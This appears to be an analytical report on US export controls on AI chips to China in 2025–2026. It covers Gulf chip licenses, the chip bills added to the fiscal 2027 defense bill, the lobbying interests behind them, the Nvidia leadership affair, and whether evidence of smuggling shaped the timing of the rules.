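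Chinese companies will buy weaker American chips in large numbers if they can. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. The cards are probably better suited to running models than to training them, so they compete more with Huawei's chips than with smuggled Blackwells. If Nvidia delivers them and Beijing lets them in, they will be a better test of whether American sales hurt Huawei than the H200 has been.

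About three months of small deliveries is too little to show whether legal sales reduce smuggling. A fair test would require Beijing to admit H200s freely for perhaps a year, and someone to record the prices of H200s and smuggled Blackwells each month. If both prices fell, the legal chips would be replacing the smuggled ones, but not if only the H200 price fell. Nvidia is no longer shipping, so even the small test that began in August has stopped for now.

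### The Gulf

The United States licenses much better chips to the Gulf than to China. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. The companies had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements, and BIS would monitor their compliance. The department did not give the detailed terms in its announcement.

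Each license is about the size of ByteDance's project in Malaysia and more than ten times DePue's best estimate for the cluster that trained Kimi K3. Together, the two licenses cover about 175,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what BIS had approved for China by May 2026 if nearly all those chips were H200s. The United States thus offered China more computing power than it offered these two Gulf companies, though the chips were older.

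BIS can enforce license conditions more easily in the Gulf than in China. The chips go directly to two large customers rather than through a chain of resellers. If they come in racks of 72, each company will have fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. Both customers' governments also want to satisfy American inspectors because they hope to buy many more chips. In May 2025, according to Reuters, the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centers in the UAE. G42's license covers only about a third of its share for one year, so violating it would put much larger purchases at risk.

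G42 had also partly dropped its Chinese suppliers. American officials worried about its ties to China, and it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Advocates of selling chips to China hope for this kind of dependence on American technology. Abu Dhabi, which had no chipmaker of its own to protect, accepted that dependence, but Beijing is trying to avoid it.

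The main risk in the Gulf is probably that Chinese developers will use the chips there remotely, rather than that someone will ship them to China. G42 and Humain both want to sell computing power to outside customers, and a license for 35,000 Blackwells would do little to constrain China if a few thousand of them were used to train a Chinese model. The November 2026 rule on rentals applies everywhere, so a data center in the Gulf would need a license to rent more than about 300 Blackwells to Chinese companies. BIS still depends on operators to identify their tenants, but it can refuse them the next shipment if they don't.

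## How Congress and lobbyists have responded

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and opened a way to license the much stronger H200, all without a vote in Congress. Many members of both parties want to write export limits into law so that a president can't relax them as part of a trade deal. On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators put three chip bills into the text of the annual defense bill. Neither chamber had voted on that text by the morning of December 9.

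### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks and his allies made their first serious attempt to limit chip sales to China in 2025 with the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have required chipmakers to give American companies priority, according to a news story on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Chinese buyers would have got only the chips Americans didn't want. While chips were scarce, this would have worked much like a ban, but the restriction would have eased as supply caught up with demand.

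Nvidia opposed the act and said it never deprived American customers to serve others. Microsoft publicly supported the act, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have been among the first customers served under the act.

The Senate included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which it passed that October. Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that members like to attach other bills to the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A bill that would never get time on the Senate floor can become law this way. But the two chambers must first agree on a common text, and a few party leaders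 and committee chairs decide what stays in it.

On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang met Trump and then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, and told reporters it was wise to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the NDAA. Negotiators dropped the act from the compromise text. They released that text on December 7, according to Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

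The next day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. BIS then adopted a weaker form of the act's main idea in its January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. But each exporter certifies this about its own orders, and BIS can remove the requirement without congressional approval.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Banks tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, announcing on July 15, 2026, that it was in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By July 17, lawmakers were also moving to add the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Taiwan and supply chains also featured prominently in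 both chambers' proposals, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026).

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That did not guarantee success, because the GAIN AI Act had got at least as far the year before and failed.

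Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, endorsed the chip bills on December 3, the day Huang testified before the committee. Politico wrote that he did so "for the first time", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. Negotiators are reluctant to include a measure if the chairman responsible for the subject objects.

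Negotiators released the text on the evening of December 8, and Banks announced the next day that his act was in it, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, which cover the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the State Department, water projects and forests. A president who disliked only the chip measures would have to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

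The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, was due to take up the bill on December 9. Both chambers would then have to pass the same text and send it to the president. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). But congressional leaders might tie the defense bill to a stopgap budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

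### What the AI Overwatch and Match Acts would do

The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028, about four years after Nvidia introduced Blackwell. The H200 is a generation older, and BIS could keep licensing it case by case.

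The ban would change little at first, because BIS already refuses licenses for Blackwells by default. But today Trump could allow Blackwell sales as abruptly as he allowed sales of the H200, perhaps in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers buy mostly from China. Under the act, he would first need Congress to change the law. That requirement would bind the current administration too, although Banks presents it as protection against a later one.

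An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would have given Congress 30 days to review and block licenses for advanced chips bound for China, much as it reviews large arms sales. To stop an arms sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and it has never stopped one that way. Under a ban, by contrast, a president who wanted to sell the chips would have to win over Congress.

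The ban on direct sales wouldn't have kept Blackwell chips from the developers of the six models that DePue matched to them, since none of those developers is known to have bought the chips under a license. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are, addresses smuggling more directly, and the November rule addresses rentals.

The Match Act would ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to countries of concern and press allies to stop servicing the tools in Chinese factories, according to press reports that Techkoll summarizes. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, probably has the most at stake of any foreign company. The servicing provision could hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than the sales ban would, because they already own many of ASML's older machines, which need constant maintenance.

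The act would also partly address Huang's argument that chip controls hand Huawei a protected market, by making it harder for SMIC to expand production. But it relies on other governments to impose costs on their own companies. Washington has some power over them because the machines contain American technology, but using that power would add to the burden on allies that Milton Mueller and other critics of the controls complain about.

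Banks called the package the most extensive export-control legislation in American history, according to Techkoll. That may be true of legislation, since the main chip controls are regulations that BIS wrote under the much more general act of 2018.

### Who lobbied, and what they stand to gain

American companies with their own lobbyists have to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which issues they worked on. But they report only one total, and they don't have to disclose which side they took. A rise in Nvidia's total therefore wouldn't show how much it spent fighting a particular bill. The reports for the last three months of 2026, when negotiators settled the text, aren't due until January 20, 2027.

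The reports may also miss some of the most important lobbying. Under the disclosure law, someone doesn't count as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client or employer, so Huang can talk to the president about export rules without registering.

It is easier to establish what each group has asked for and what it would gain:

| Group | What it has asked for | Its interest |
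|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Freer sales; no GAIN AI Act | A Chinese AI market that Huang put at $50 billion |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | No location-tracking mandate | Its members sell chips worldwide |
| Microsoft and Amazon | The GAIN AI Act | Earlier access to scarce chips |
| Anthropic | Tighter rules and more enforcement | Weaker Chinese competitors and more chips for American buyers |
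| FDD Action and the Center for AI Safety | Tighter controls (FDD Action); the Chip Security Act (Center for AI Safety) | No chips or models to sell |

Nvidia is mostly defending sales it hopes to make in China. Licensed sales there were already a tiny part of its revenue before it stopped shipping in November, so the Overwatch Act would cost it almost nothing this year. But the act would rule out Blackwell sales that could be worth many billions of dollars if Trump and Beijing ever agreed to them. AMD has a similar but smaller interest because it also applied for licenses to sell to China.

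Cloud companies' interests depend on the measure. Microsoft and Amazon would have gained from priority access to chips. The November rule also favors American-owned data centers in Malaysia and the other listed countries over local competitors. A Singaporean company like Aolani, which planned its business around a large Chinese tenant, has much more to lose and much less influence in Washington.

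Anthropic's interest is roughly the opposite of Nvidia's. It competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba for customers and needs huge numbers of chips itself. It also supplies some of the evidence in the debate, including its counts of Chinese companies' exchanges with its Claude models. Its interest is a reason for outsiders to check its figures, just as Huang's interest was a reason to check his claim that no chips were being diverted.

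The US Chamber of Commerce has members on several sides of the dispute. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the armed services committees on October 6, supported changes to military purchasing and a law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks. It also asked Congress to drop a limit on share buybacks by defense contractors. Even a company that disliked the chip measures might want the bill to pass because so many other interests are at stake in it.

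In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should keep the chip measures out of the defense bill and protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The procedural case for a "clean" bill is reasonable, because most members will vote on the defense bill as a whole and few will study its chip provisions. Supporters can reply that the provisions had been public for months and that the Senate would probably never vote on them separately.

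### The Nvidia affair

On November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board said it would investigate Jensen Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom American officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). The executive was Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. In his December 1 statement to House members, Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with her (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*).

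Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on November 12. The same day, the company made Colette Kress interim chief executive and appointed the first chair in its board's history. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on November 22, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The Associated Press described him as chief executive on December 5.

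According to Orton, Trump wrote that the attorney general knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in bringing him back. But Trump also said Nvidia should continue its "thorough internal investigation" of whether it had complied with export controls. The scandal evidently didn't turn Trump against Huang, but it made it harder for the president to treat Nvidia's compliance as settled.

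The Nvidia scandal strengthened a campaign already under way in Congress. On November 10, Democrats called for renewed oversight of chip exports, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*. They had won the midterm elections and were preparing to take control of Congress. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* for the American Enterprise Institute, accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

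At the December hearing, Scott said "our national security was jeopardized", according to Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". Her second question targeted the administration, which had licensed the H200 sales. Political Wire reported the same day that Tom Cotton, a Republican, would push the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump.

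Huang's answers in the House interview probably didn't help him. Over 12 hours, the committees counted 138 instances of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every three minutes, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The head of a company that size can honestly not know many details, and a hostile committee has every reason to count such answers. But Huang had told the public in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and that assurance is less credible if he knew so little about it.

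The affair gave lawmakers reason to ask what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, but it provided no new figures on how many chips reached China and didn't show which developers used them. It also weakened Huang, the industry's best advocate. On December 3, 2026, he answered questions about smuggling before the Banking Committee, whose chairman backed the chip bills. A year earlier, he had visited the committee's Republicans to argue against the GAIN AI Act.

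### Whether evidence of use changed policy

The timing of American rule changes doesn't fit very well with the idea that they were driven by evidence of Chinese developers using restricted chips. If that evidence had been driving policy, new evidence should usually have led to tighter rules fairly soon afterwards.

| Date | Evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2025 | | Negotiators drop the GAIN AI Act |
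| December 8, 2025 | | Trump says he will allow H200 sales |
| December 10, 2025 | The Information reports that DeepSeek uses smuggled Blackwells | |
| January 15, 2026 | | The rule easing H200 sales takes effect |
| February 23 | An official says DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwells | |
| March | Press reports on ByteDance's project in Malaysia; charges in the Super Micro case | |
| May 31 | | BIS clarifies that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses |
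| July | A White House official accuses Moonshot of breaking the rules | The Overwatch Act enters the Senate's defense bill |
| November 12 | DePue publishes his analysis of model weights | |
| November 16 | | Commerce issues the rule on rentals |
| December 8 | | Negotiators include the three chip bills |

Trump announced the easing of H200 sales two days before the DeepSeek report appeared, so the decision wasn't a response to the report. The rule took effect five weeks after the report, and the administration could have reconsidered but didn't. By May 11, BIS had approved licenses for about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, even though a senior official had said in February that DeepSeek was using Blackwells.

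The officials who gave those approvals may have accepted the evidence but drawn a different conclusion from the one Congress drew. An official could believe that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwells illegally, that prosecutors should deal with it, and that selling older chips legally was still good policy.

Trade talks explain the easing of chip controls better than the evidence about foreign developers' chip use does. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year trade truce, and Trump allowed H200 sales less than six weeks later. Lobbying by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who met Trump five days before the H200 announcement, is a plausible second cause. The trade talks and the lobbying would have reinforced each other, because concessions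 on chips are easier to make when the country's most valuable chipmaker is asking for them.

DePue's analysis is very unlikely to have prompted the November rule, which came four days later. BIS had asked for advice on rentals in 2023, and Commerce could hardly have drafted, reviewed and issued a complicated rule in four days. The analysis also doesn't show that anyone rented chips, so it gave little reason to restrict rentals rather than step up the search for smugglers.

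Huang resigned on the day DePue published, so the scandal could explain the timing just as well. The midterm elections had also been held less than two weeks earlier, and the 2025 truce was originally due to expire on November 10. All this happened within two weeks, so the causes can't be told apart by their dates. The scandal is the most plausible reason that Commerce finished a long-delayed rule that month, because critics were asking why the department hadn't acted, but it doesn't explain why the department had already been working on the rule.

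Congress offers a better comparison because it negotiated a defense bill in both years. Negotiators removed a Senate chip measure that Nvidia opposed in 2025, but kept three chip measures in 2026. Lawmakers had proposed those three by July, months before the scandal and the elections, so neither event can have prompted them. By then, lawmakers had seen the Super Micro indictment, the reports on ByteDance and the official's claim about DeepSeek, which very likely helped win support for the measures.

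But the GAIN AI Act also had plenty of support in the Senate, and it failed in the final negotiations. In 2026, however, the last holdout, Scott, agreed. He backed the bills about three weeks after Huang's resignation, on the day of a hearing that the scandal had made the biggest event in Congress that week. He may also have been thinking about the elections. The bills would expire if Republicans didn't pass them by early January, when the new Congress begins, and Democrats could then write their own. Nvidia had a similar reason not to fight too hard, since a ban that mostly matches current policy might be better for the company than whatever Congress produced in 2027.

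The Overwatch Act was also easier for the White House to accept than the GAIN AI Act, which would have interfered with sales Trump was about to allow. The Overwatch Act's ban covers chips his officials already say are off-limits, so negotiators might have let it through even without new evidence or a scandal.

Evidence seems to have influenced what the government restricted more than when it acted. The November rule singles out Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Press reports or American officials had already said that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips, or planning to, in the first four. ByteDance had its project in Malaysia and was discussing more chips in Indonesia, Moonshot allegedly used GB300s in Thailand, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Officials would probably have restricted rentals eventually, but without those reports they would have known much less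 about where to look.
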